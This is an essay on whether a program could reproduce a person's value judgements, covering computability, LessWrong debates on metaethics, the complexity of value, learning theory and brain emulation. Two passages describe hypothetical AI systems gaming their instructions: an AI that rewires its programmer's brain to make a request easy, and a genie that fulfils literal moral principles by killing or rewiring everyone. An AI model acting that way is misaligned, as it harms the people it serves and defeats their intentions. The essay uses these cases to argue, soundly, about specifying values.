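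Muraleedharan (2022), in *Turing Machines Cannot Simulate the Human Mind*, applies a view like Copeland's to people. He describes an "Abhi machine" that repeatedly measures a two-state quantum system and writes down a 0 or a 1 each time. The device could produce any infinite string of these digits, including uncomputable ones, so he concludes that it can compute them, and he suggests that brains work in a similar way. But computing a function means giving the right output for each input, and this device could do so only by luck, as a coin could on a true-or-false exam.

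Random digits don't help a machine answer questions that have a definite answer. Suppose a program that tosses a fair coin gives the right answer to every question more than half the time. An ordinary Turing machine can work through all the possible series of tosses, adding up the probability of those that lead to each answer, and stop when the total for one answer passes one half. So a program that tosses coins can't solve the halting problem, because an ordinary Turing machine could then solve it too, which is impossible.

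A program that can toss a coin can also imitate a random process, in that it can give each result with the right probability. Suppose Justice Stewart's brain had a 70 per cent chance of producing the verdict "ban" after he saw a certain borderline film. A program can use coin tosses to generate a random number between 0 and 1, and ban the film if the number is below 0.7. Its verdict may differ from Stewart's on a given viewing, but so might the verdict of an exact physical duplicate of Stewart.

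This assumes that a machine can compute the probabilities. Savelyev points out that the laws of physics might fix a probability that is uncomputable. In practice we could round that probability off. We would need to count more than 10¹⁹ verdicts to detect an error in the tenth decimal place, which would take centuries even at a billion verdicts a second.

### How many states can a brain be in?

There is also a positive reason to think that brains are computable, which is that they are finite. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein used the physics of black holes to derive a limit on how much information a region of space can hold. For a sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E*, the limit in bits is

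2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2),

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If we treat a brain as a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres and a mass of 1.5 kilograms, and use Einstein's *E* = *mc*² for the energy, the result is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The number of distinguishable states is 2 raised to that power, which has nearly 10⁴² digits when written out. This is surely far more than matter for thinking, since moving one atom in Stewart's head would not normally change his mind about a film.

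If the limit is correct, a brain is closer to a finite automaton than to a Turing machine, because it has no unlimited tape. Quantum physics also allows combinations of the distinguishable states, but a finite list of numbers can describe each one. The laws that take the brain from one moment to the next can then be written as a finite table of numbers. A program can contain that table, rounded to any accuracy we like, even if no program could generate the exact numbers. The full table would be too big for any computer we could build, but it would fit on a Turing machine's unlimited tape.

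Lucas's argument looks weaker when applied to a finite brain. Infinitely many machines have infinitely many Gödel sentences, most of which are too long for any human to read. D. Boyer objected in 1983 that a person's lifetime output is finite, so a machine could store it. Lucas replied that the question was about what he *could* do, not what he would do. But if Bekenstein's limit is right, what a brain could do without pencil and paper is also limited, however long it lives.

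Muraleedharan also credits people with infinite abilities in the other arguments. In one, a Turing machine is asked, "Is your memory infinite?" It can't find out by inspecting its tape, because it would never reach the end. The mathematician who defined the machine knows that the answer is yes. But the mathematician knows this from the definition and hasn't inspected the tape either. A program that just prints "yes" would also be right. Muraleedharan objects that the program would be wrong if someone moved it to a machine with a finite tape, but a person who had to inspect an unknown tape would do no better than the machine.

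Another argument depends on a person being able to pick a number at random from all the whole numbers, with every number equally likely. Nobody can do this, because no such probabilities exist. The probabilities would have to add up to one, but their total would be infinite if each had the same positive value, and zero if each were zero.

Muraleedharan also argues that a robot controlled by a Turing machine could not do everything people can do in every possible environment, because there are more possible environments than programs. But a robot doesn't need a separate program for each environment, because a single program can respond differently to different inputs. Even a program that just copies its input can produce as many different strings as there are inputs. Environments also outnumber programs in this argument only because it includes environments with infinitely many objects, and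 nobody has shown that people can cope with those.

### Could anyone find out?

Suppose a woman claims she can solve the halting problem, and she is right about a thousand test programs. A lookup table, which is a program that only retrieves stored answers, could have given the same thousand answers. This is true of any finite number of tests, so no finite set of observations could prove that she was doing something no Turing machine can do.

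We also couldn't check many of her answers by experiment, because no amount of waiting can confirm that a program never halts, although mathematicians can sometimes prove it. Somebody who claims to multiply is easier to test, because we can check any answer and try larger numbers for as long as we have time.

Scientists accept many laws on finite evidence, so if the woman kept being right about problems that nobody else had solved, it might become reasonable to believe her. It would always be possible, though, that she had an excellent method that would eventually fail. People show no sign of having such a talent. Mathematicians needed decades and a lot of help from computers to settle which Turing machines with only five working states halt when started on a tape of zeros, finishing in 2024.

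Finite observations can't prove that a brain *is* computable either, because its next response could always differ from the program's prediction. The evidence has to come from physics. A well-tested theory that implied uncomputable behaviour in neurons would be a good reason to believe that such behaviour occurs, but no such theory exists.

The film censor may not depend on the answer, because there are only finitely many digital films of up to ten hours at a given picture and sound quality. If Stewart would have given a definite verdict on each in some fixed setting, a lookup table could contain all his verdicts, even if his brain did something that no Turing machine can do.

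## What do writers on LessWrong conclude from a computable brain?

LessWrong opened in 2009 as the successor to *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had posted essays on reasoning, minds and morality. Its official subject is human rationality, but many members work in computing, and they often discuss how a machine could come to share human aims. Its best-known writers accept step 5 of the argument from computability, that some program gives the same value judgements as a given person. They think it would be very hard to reproduce those judgements in software, as step 6 requires.

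### The usual position

In one thread, a mathematical physicist asked why it is wrong to kill a person but not to turn off a computer, if people are nothing but Turing machines. A commenter replied that apple pie and napalm are both nothing but atoms, yet only one is safe to eat, because their atoms form different molecules. In the same way, the commenter argued, a person and a desktop computer run different programs. The commenter admitted having no idea what makes the human program special.

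Another commenter argued, much as in steps 1 to 3, that people are computable if the laws of physics in a finite volume are computable and human minds run entirely on physics. The commenter based the first claim on the known laws, and the second on neuroscience and the principle that we shouldn't assume more than we need to. The physicist complained that his opponents were assuming what they had to prove. He said the question was still open, and someone replied that it wasn't open on Less Wrong.

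One contributor also addressed the worry about accuracy, arguing that the random jostling of molecules in a warm brain probably disturbs it more than the small errors in a good simulation would. If thinking survives the jostling, it should survive the errors too. The economist Robin Hanson has similarly argued that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts of a brain's state that carry signals should be well isolated from the rest. If Justice Stewart had been a tenth of a degree colder, nearly every atom in his head would have been in a different place, but he would still have recognised a crude pornographic film. This is a good reason to expect a program to match his clear verdicts, though not his borderline ones, which the jostling might decide.

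It is hard to say how standard this position is. A member polled the site using questions from a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, which covered physicalism and teleportation but not whether brains are computable. The site's 2024 census had only 279 respondents. Of those who answered the question about religion, 64 per cent were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual and 4 per cent were committed theists, so probably few members reject step 1 because they believe in a soul. The way members argue is better evidence. One critic of the "standard LW-computationalist frame" complained that members had always assumed it without arguing for it. Another member, who mostly agreed with the frame, conceded that the consensus "was frankly poorly argued".

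### Doubts on the site

That critic argued against computationalism, saying that computation is part of our description of a brain, as contour lines are part of a map, and that people who expect to survive as a computer file have confused the map with the land. Another member thought computationalism was the only reasonable view of consciousness, but doubted that a person's identity would survive being copied. Someone could hold either view and still accept that a simulation of Stewart would ban the same films he did.

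In the thread about killing people and turning off computers, one commenter said that he could lift a rock and a Turing machine couldn't. Somebody replied that he couldn't either, because his brain can only send signals down his spinal column. A more careful objection drew on work by the computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin, who argue that a system exchanging signals with its surroundings as it runs does something that Turing's model leaves out. This might matter for a conversation, but it matters less for a censor who watches a film and then gives a verdict, because the whole film can be on the tape before the machine starts.

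Chris Hallquist had read that the laws of physics are computable, and asked in *Can somebody explain this to me?* whether this rules out hypercomputers, devices that solve problems no Turing machine can solve. He already thought some proposals for them were confused, such as those that depend on measuring a quantity with infinite precision.

One commenter replied that computable laws are not enough to rule out hypercomputation. General relativity has computable laws, yet it seems to allow the arrangement described earlier, in which one computer runs for ever while an hour passes for another. The commenter listed four assumptions that would together be enough: the laws are computable, they cover everything that happens, the state of the universe at one moment fixes the rest of its history, and approximate data about that moment are enough for accurate predictions. If all four were true and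 the universe contained a hypercomputer, a Turing machine could simulate it and so compute something no Turing machine can compute. This is a contradiction, so the universe could not contain a hypercomputer.

Other members doubted that the two computers could work even if relativity allows them. A real computer gives off heat, so an endless run would release infinite radiation in a finite time. One member also explained why the scheme needs unlimited memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so after 2ⁿ steps it must have either halted or returned to an earlier state, and in the second case it will repeat itself forever. If a brain's memory is finite, a brain without outside input would gain nothing from infinite time either.

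Deutsch's principle that one universal machine can simulate every finite physical system leaves open how fast the simulation would run. A commenter wrote that either computers can simulate minds or everything we know about physics and human biology is wrong. Another member thought this too strong. If intelligence turned out to depend on quantum computing, an ordinary computer couldn't run it at any useful speed, although a quantum computer presumably could. Step 5 would still be true, since it sets no time limit, but anyone attempting step 6 would need different hardware.

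### A fixed question

Yudkowsky set out his view of moral judgement in a series of essays in 2008. In *The Meaning of Right* he proposed to explain the word "should" by asking how a certain mental procedure feels to the person whose brain is running it. This seems to make morality a matter of taste, because if "right" means whatever my brain's procedure favours, a change in my brain could apparently make murder right.

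Yudkowsky answered this worry in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, which starts with an AI told to "Do what I want". If its programmer wants something hard to provide, the AI can follow the instruction by altering the programmer's brain so that he wants something easy. Yudkowsky then compares two calculators. When someone presses the keys for 2 + 3, the first calculator works out the sum. The second works out what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks moral words work like the first calculator, because what we name by "right" is "a fixed question, or perhaps a fixed framework". In his view, a pill that made someone approve of murder would only make him answer a different question, and murder would still be wrong.

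The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that this account leaves no room for disagreement. Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If Bob means only that his own morality prohibits abortion, he is surely right, and Sally has nothing to dispute.

Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that Bob may well be wrong about his own morality. It is a "compact folded specification" that unfolds into verdicts, not a list of the opinions Bob would state if asked, and he can't see all of those verdicts in advance. Yudkowsky compares it to a Turing machine that has six states and two symbols and writes about 4.64 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it halts. Its table has at most twelve rules, compared with six for the adding machine described earlier, but someone could know them all by heart and still have no idea how many ones the machine would write.

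Bob could go wrong in several ways when he thinks about abortion. He might believe, falsely, that a fetus is aware of the outside world. He might have an idea of a person that he formed while confused about consciousness and would give up if he understood consciousness better. He might have rejected his Christian upbringing as a source of moral guidance without noticing that it still changes what he concludes. Or he might think that God's commands determine what is right, and so adopt rules he would drop if he lost that belief.

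A perfect simulation of Bob's brain would repeat all these mistakes. It would satisfy step 5, because it would give the same verdicts as Bob, but it would not directly give the verdicts of what Yudkowsky calls Bob's morality. To get those, somebody would have to decide which influences on Bob are errors, and Yudkowsky mentions that he and Hanson disagree about how far to trust Bob's own judgement of this. Chappell asked which facts about Bob define his morality. If his morality is whatever he would believe after hearing every fact and argument, it would include any mistake he stubbornly refuses to give up. The unfolding, like unlimited reflection, might also never finish.

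For Bob and Sally to disagree, they must also be asking the same question. Yudkowsky imagines one machine that only wants to make paperclips and another that only wants to make pencils. They act differently, but neither is mistaken about anything, so they have nothing to argue about. He thinks it would be extreme to say this of two human beings. Even a psychopath shares our moral framework if he would take a pill to stop being one once he knew all the facts.

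Some readers thought Yudkowsky was too hopeful. One described moral conversations that ended when both people agreed their premises were too far apart to continue. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would also tell a gay man that he would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. Whether Yudkowsky is right matters for step 6. If he is, the religious traditionalist and the radical feminist who want to ban different films may share a specification from which at least one of them has drawn the wrong conclusions. If he isn't, reproducing both people's judgements needs two programs.

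### Pigliucci's criticisms

In *By Which It May Be Judged* Yudkowsky imagines three people who find a pie at the same time. One wants all of it, another thinks they should each have a third, and the last wants to give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky argues that fairness here is a mathematical procedure that gives each person a third. He adds that no physical change, such as rewriting a stone tablet of moral laws, could make it right to slaughter babies. He concludes that moral judgement is logic "all the way down".

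Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, disagreed. He argued that in mathematics we can check whether an argument is a proof, but people constantly make moral arguments that other moral arguments can reverse. If he is right, someone who wrote a program for moral reasoning might still have no agreed way to check its answers.

In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) mostly sided with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that logic includes reasoning from evidence and probabilities, where nobody expects a mathematical proof, and that people also dispute well-established facts such as evolution. But he rejected "all the way down" because logic needs starting points. Neither logic nor physics implies that conscious life is better than paperclips. He thinks we start from that judgement because of our biology as social animals.

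Ian Pollock, who wrote for the same blog as Pigliucci, replied that the two disagreed less than it seemed. Yudkowsky could agree that biology explains why people care about morality and not about paperclips. Pigliucci thought this would contradict "all the way down". The calculator example suggests how Yudkowsky might hold both views. The history of a calculator explains why one of its keys means "add", but not why 2 + 3 is 5. In the same way, evolution could explain which question people ask when they ask what is right, while logic determines the answer. Pigliucci is still correct that logic alone doesn't determine the question, so anyone who writes the program needs to know a great deal about human beings.

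He also complained that people at LessWrong are "fixated on algorithms". He wrote that no serious philosopher would think about informal ethical reasoning in that way. He argued that algorithms must be even less useful in ethics than in number theory, where no program can produce all the truths and nothing else. But as far as anyone knows, people can't list all those truths either, and a program that reproduces a person's value judgements only has to do as well as that person.

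Pollock defended the algorithms by saying that any rule leading from states of the world to evaluations can be written as one. The halting problem shows that this is false in general, but it is true when there are finitely many cases, as with the censor's films. Pollock also argued, more practically, that writing a principle as an algorithm exposes its gaps. "The greatest good for the greatest number", for example, doesn't specify whether to maximise the total or the average. Pigliucci answered that if an algorithm is just a clear statement of what one means, the word adds only "a patina of pseudo-rigor".

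His last complaint was about uploading, which means moving a human mind into a computer. He sees no good reason to think consciousness is an algorithm, and regards the idea as a disguised form of the belief that mind and body are separate. Like Searle's argument, this objection doesn't count against a program that only has to give the right verdicts.

### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky is also one of the main defenders of the complexity of value, the thesis that human values can't be derived from any short description. This is compatible with his "compact" specification, which could fill a library and still be much shorter than a list of verdicts on every possible film.

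His main argument for the thesis comes from evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads an animal's genes. It gave people hunger, lust, curiosity, love for their children, a sense of fairness and many other motives that each helped their ancestors to reproduce, but it didn't give them a general desire to spread their genes. People still have these motives when acting on them doesn't spread their genes, which is why they can enjoy sex while using contraception. A programmer therefore can't replace the long list of human motives with the single aim of spreading genes, because people don't share that aim.

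The argument is good evidence that our values have many parts, but it doesn't prove that they have no short description, since a few simple learning rules might produce many different motives. It also makes the idea of a shared morality harder to defend. Yudkowsky calls our evolved motives "godshatter", and one reader of *The Meaning of Right* accepted most of his analysis but doubted that these motives add up to the same morality in each person.

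Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, try to show what goes wrong when someone substitutes a short description for human values. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In their thought experiment, an all-powerful genie says it will return in fifty years to enforce, exactly and for ever, whatever moral principles we give it. If we tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant possible experience. If we tell it to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If we tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

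A more exact definition of pleasure doesn't help. Muehlhauser and Helm cite research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A machine with that definition could make people's brains add as much gloss as possible to the experience of lying still. Rules such as "never harm a human" also fail, because sometimes every available action, including doing nothing, will harm somebody.

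These disasters depend partly on the genie's power. A film censor that left out half of what people care about would make some bad rulings, but it wouldn't rebuild the universe. The failure of every moral theory so far doesn't prove that the next one will fail. Muehlhauser and Helm offer the story as an "intuition pump", a way to draw out our intuitions. The story does show that a principle can sound right to nearly everyone and still leave out most of what they want.

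LessWrong members disagree about whether a programmer would need to write all this down. Several commenters on the pornography puzzle rejected its premise that vague concepts must first become perfectly clear. One argued that a machine could start with an uncertain guess about a word's meaning and improve it as it saw more cases. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Magical Categories*, part of a dispute with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, that examples alone don't determine which category a machine will learn. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later proposed avoiding the description by defining a person's values in terms of what a simulation of that person would conclude.

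## If a program exists, does that help anyone find it?

Step 5 of the argument from computability is the claim that some program gives the same value judgements as a given person. For a finite list of cases, this is true of everyone, because a lookup table can store the person's verdicts. It is true of a censor who tosses a coin over every film, and it would be true even if Justice Stewart's verdicts came from an immaterial soul. So for a finite list of films, step 5 needs no support from steps 1 to 4. For the same reason, it gives very little support to step 6, the claim that we can reproduce human value judgements in software.

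### The size of the table

Suppose the censor rules on written descriptions of films, each 200 characters long and written with 30 symbols (the letters, a space and some punctuation). There are 30²⁰⁰ such descriptions, or about 10²⁹⁵, so a table with a 1 or a 0 for each would take up that many bits. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits on any process that anyone could observe, so nobody will ever build the table.

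Most of the descriptions are gibberish, but leaving those out still leaves too many. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit of information. At that rate there would be around 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sensible descriptions, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth (about 10⁵⁰).

Aaronson makes a similar point about conversation. If two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one decides that the other is conscious, a finite table could hold a suitable reply to every possible history of their conversation. He argues that if something prevents computers from passing as human, it therefore has nothing to do with computability. Penrose had considered such tables, and asked how we could tell a computer that lists true theorems from one that lists false ones. Aaronson thinks this abandons Penrose's original claim, that people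 can do something no computer can. But it is a good question to ask about step 6, because one of the possible tables contains Stewart's verdicts, and nobody could pick it out without already knowing them.

A table saves time by using memory. In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) describe a child multiplying 771 by 81. She knows 7 × 8 by heart and works out the rest. If she had memorised every product of three-digit numbers, she would have nothing to work out. They argue that a huge table like this computes answers without really solving the problem. Somebody has to solve it to fill in the table, which for the censor means ruling on 10²⁹⁵ descriptions.

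The brain is far smaller than the table, with roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, yet a person can respond to any of the descriptions. If brains are computable, this suggests that a program much shorter than the table could do the same. Nobody has proved this, and Aaronson discusses the opposite speculation, that a program able to pass as human would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program might exist but take exponential resources to find, in which case people might never be able to write it.

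### What examples leave open

One way to look for the program is to collect examples of Stewart's verdicts. There are 2 to the power 10²⁹⁵ ways to classify all the descriptions as "ban" or "allow". Each example halves the number of classifications that fit, so *n* examples leave 2 to the power (10²⁹⁵ − *n*). A million examples barely change that exponent. For any description that Stewart hasn't ruled on, exactly half of the remaining classifications ban it, so the examples alone give no reason to expect one verdict rather than the other.

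To get any further, a learner has to favour some classifications over others that fit the examples equally well. Machine learning researchers call this preference an inductive bias. For example, they often design image-recognition networks to apply the same pattern detectors to every part of a picture, because a cat on the left looks much like a cat on the right.

Another natural bias is towards short programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first billion digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can generate them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, and 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. The same is true of tables of verdicts, which are very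 long strings. If Stewart's verdicts came from something as small as a brain, his table must be a rare exception.

Switching between two programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can start with a translator for the other. No program can compute this length, called Kolmogorov complexity, for every string. If one could, we could build it into a larger program that searches for a string whose complexity exceeds the larger program's length, and prints that string. The string would then have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible. So someone with a program that matched Stewart might still be unable to tell whether a much shorter one existed.

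If a short program exists, learning from examples is possible in principle. Suppose some program of at most a million bits gives all of Stewart's verdicts. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ programs no longer than this. A program that is wrong about more than 1 per cent of descriptions has less than a 0.99ᵐ chance of fitting *m* examples chosen at random. With 70 million examples, this chance is tiny even when multiplied by the number of programs. So any program of at most a million bits that fits all the examples is almost certain to be right at least 99 per cent of the time, provided that new descriptions come from the same source as the examples. Seventy million is an imaginable number, but Stewart could never have given that many verdicts.

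A concept can be simple to people and still take a lot of code. Yudkowsky's example in *Magical Categories* was a smile. We can describe a smile as the expression of a happy person because we already have the ideas of happiness and of a person. A program that starts from nothing would have to include those ideas, so a program that detects a certain curved shape may be much shorter. If both programs fit all the training examples, a bias towards short programs favours the shape detector, which is wrong because it would also count a tiny smiley face as a smile.

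Mathematicians also define the complexity of one string *given* another, which is the length of the shortest program that reads the second string and prints the first. Given a large library of books and films about people, the extra program for picking out smiles, or obscene films, might be fairly short. This is compatible with the complexity of value, the thesis that human values have no short description, because the library is long. A short extra program could also make learning much easier. If it had 1,000 bits instead of a million, the calculation above would give about 70,000 examples instead of 70 million.

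### Searching for a program that fits

Even with enough examples, nobody can find the program by trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs one by one. Finding a solution can be much harder than checking it. Šekrst and Skansi imagine a conference organiser who has rooms for 100 of 400 philosophers and a list of pairs who don't get along. Checking a proposed guest list takes at most 4,950 comparisons, one for each pair of guests, but there are about 10⁹⁶ possible lists.

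P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve quickly, and NP is the set for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The organiser's problem is NP-complete, so a quick method for it would give quick methods for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

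Training even a tiny neural network can be this hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, which shows that deciding whether any choice of weights makes a three-unit network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) proves a more general result. If quick programs can't solve every NP problem even using random numbers, then there are kinds of pattern that a modest number of examples is enough to identify, but that no quick program can learn from any modest number of examples.

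These theorems are about the worst case. They show that some sets of examples are too hard for any quick method, but not whether the sets that arise in practice are. A LessWrong post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, argues that complexity theory therefore sets no practical limits on what AI or people can do. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes that AI already provides most of the good things that people expected if P turned out to equal NP. To know whether a program like Stewart is hard to find, we need information about his verdicts that general theorems about learning can't provide.

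### Equations that nobody can write down

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that people will never obtain a program with human intelligence, however powerful computers become. In their view, a computer can only run algorithms, an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being. They contrast "logic systems", which explicit equations can describe, with complex systems such as organisms, which keep evolving and behave differently in different contexts. They are materialists, and their argument doesn't rely on brains being uncomputable.

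They discuss the argument that a brain is a physical system and that Deutsch's universal quantum computer can simulate any such system. They accept that a complex system's dynamics may be computable once somebody knows them. But to simulate a brain this way, we would need its equations, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, and a description of the surroundings that constantly affect it. Nobody has this information or any way to measure it.

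A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. But the universal approximation theorem, which proves this, guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

This is a good reply to anyone who goes straight from step 5 to step 6, but it doesn't rule out other ways of getting the program. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a response to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, distinguishes emulating a system, which means copying how it works in detail, from simulating it, which requires only the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result. So a programmer who wants to reproduce Stewart's verdicts doesn't need to track the particles in his head.

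Rapaport also objects that the book shows at most that the task is impossible with present mathematics. To show more, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that no other kind of model could work. He points out that experts they cite on complex systems describe those systems as "algorithmic".

### Can anyone sample human behaviour?

Landgrebe and Smith have a separate argument against learning from examples, which depends on the idea of an ergodic process. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply your money by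 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while a typical gambler has about 50 pence.

Landgrebe and Smith think that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the situations in which a program is used will always differ from those in its training examples. If so, good results in training do not guarantee good performance later. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour of an intelligent being.

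Landgrebe and Smith are right that a program trained on past examples is not guaranteed to work on new ones. The calculation about 70 million examples assumed that new descriptions come from the same source as the old ones, and a censor trained on the films of 1964 would face very different films today. But a program can succeed without a guarantee. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone who recorded a few hundred rounds could work out the rule and write a program for it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are much less regular than the gamble, but they still need a further reason to think people's verdicts have no pattern a program could learn.

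People learn from finite samples too. Stewart had one lifetime's experience of what his community found offensive, and he had to rule on films unlike any he had seen. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since they regard the brain as entirely material, they have to accept that a finite physical object can learn from limited experience and then cope with something new. They could reply that the brain does this without using a mathematical model. That may be true, but a model might still approximate the results.

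An approximation may also be good enough. Rapaport quotes their claim that self-driving cars need reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. He replies that human drivers aren't perfect either, and that we should ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents. Similarly, if Stewart would have reversed one in twenty of his own verdicts on a second viewing, it would be strange to demand that a program agree with him every time.

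### What existing software can do

Landgrebe and Smith also make claims about existing software, and the evidence is partly against them. They write that AI-generated code has such high error rates that it raises maintenance costs and too often causes outages, but they add in a footnote that it is very effective when people review it carefully. This is a large concession, because people at software companies routinely review each other's code.

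Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. Yet they accept that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of their training data. In July 2025 experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. The contest sets new problems every year, so the systems can't have copied the solutions from their training material. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a program can check every step of a proof but can't check in the same way whether a film is obscene.

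Landgrebe and Smith's criticisms of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, are more convincing. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular programming benchmark after finding that models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. It also found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined. But some of those flaws made the tests reject correct answers, which would have made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

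Some researchers think artificial general intelligence, which Landgrebe and Smith call impossible, already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that present systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Even if they are right, a system could be generally intelligent without agreeing with anyone about films. Landgrebe and Smith's worry about unfamiliar situations may well apply more strongly to values than to code, because code that fails in a new situation often crashes, while a program that misjudges a new kind of film gives no such warning.

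### A proof that learning is intractable

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes a different case against step 6. It grants that human thought is computable, but tries to prove that learning to reproduce it from data would take astronomical resources.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She knows that a suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory. Her program only has to beat guessing by a small margin, and her method doesn't have to succeed every time. If people always choose between two verdicts, guessing is right half the time, so a program that was right 51 per cent of the time might be good enough.

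The proof uses a puzzle about strings of digits that each have the label 0 or 1. We know in advance that either some small, efficient program gets every label right, or no small program does noticeably better than chance. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these two cases apart is intractable, on standard assumptions about NP problems. The argument then runs as follows:

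1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a quick method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give it examples from Hirahara's puzzle, and treat each string as a situation and each label as what a person did.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples, repeat the whole process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
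5. This would be a quick way to solve the puzzle. Since there is no quick way, Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future can only be a "decoy" that may seem human but will behave differently from people in a vast number of situations. They think the same of programs for substantial parts of human thought, such as language or reasoning.

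Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method was supposed to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to examples that may have nothing to do with people. If the method fails on those, there is no contradiction. The proof would be valid if the method had to work on every set of examples that a program can quickly generate, but it would then show only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

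Guerzhoy supports this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet programs have done it since 2012. It would also imply that no program could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. These tasks are possible because pictures are highly structured, and designers can give a network an inductive bias that suits that structure. Human behaviour is highly structured too. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable, and he allows that we may never find the right bias.

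Verdicts could be unlearnable even if a short program produced them. A censor could encrypt each film's description with a secret key and ban the film if the result ends in 1. Anyone who had the key could write a short program to do this, but to everyone else the verdicts would look like coin tosses, however many examples they collected. People's verdicts aren't like that, since we can often guess what our friends will find offensive.

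Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from natural history. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures that use language. If no physical process could do this without astronomical resources, our existence would be an astronomically unlikely accident. This is a good reason to doubt that the task is intractable, but evolution took place across a whole planet over about four billion years. Aaronson points out that nobody can yet calculate whether that is a reasonable time for evolving a human brain.

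Evolution also had no target. Whatever values people ended up with would have been human values, whereas a programmer has to match the ones people actually have. A new member of a film board does have a target, her colleagues' standards, and she can learn them from far fewer than 70,000 films. But she already shares much of her colleagues' inductive bias because she has a human brain and a human upbringing. A program would have to get that bias from somewhere else.

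## Could the brain be copied instead of understood?

One way to give a program a human inductive bias would be to copy a human brain. Whole-brain emulation aims to reproduce a particular brain's behaviour in a program by simulating its parts and their connections. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes it as copying intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". If an emulation of Justice Stewart worked, it would reproduce his verdicts on obscenity without anyone having to write a theory of obscenity.

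Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast brain emulation with training a language model on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none. Similarly, a program trained on Stewart's written opinions has only what he put in them, whereas a copy of his brain would have whatever he would have drawn on to judge a new kind of film.

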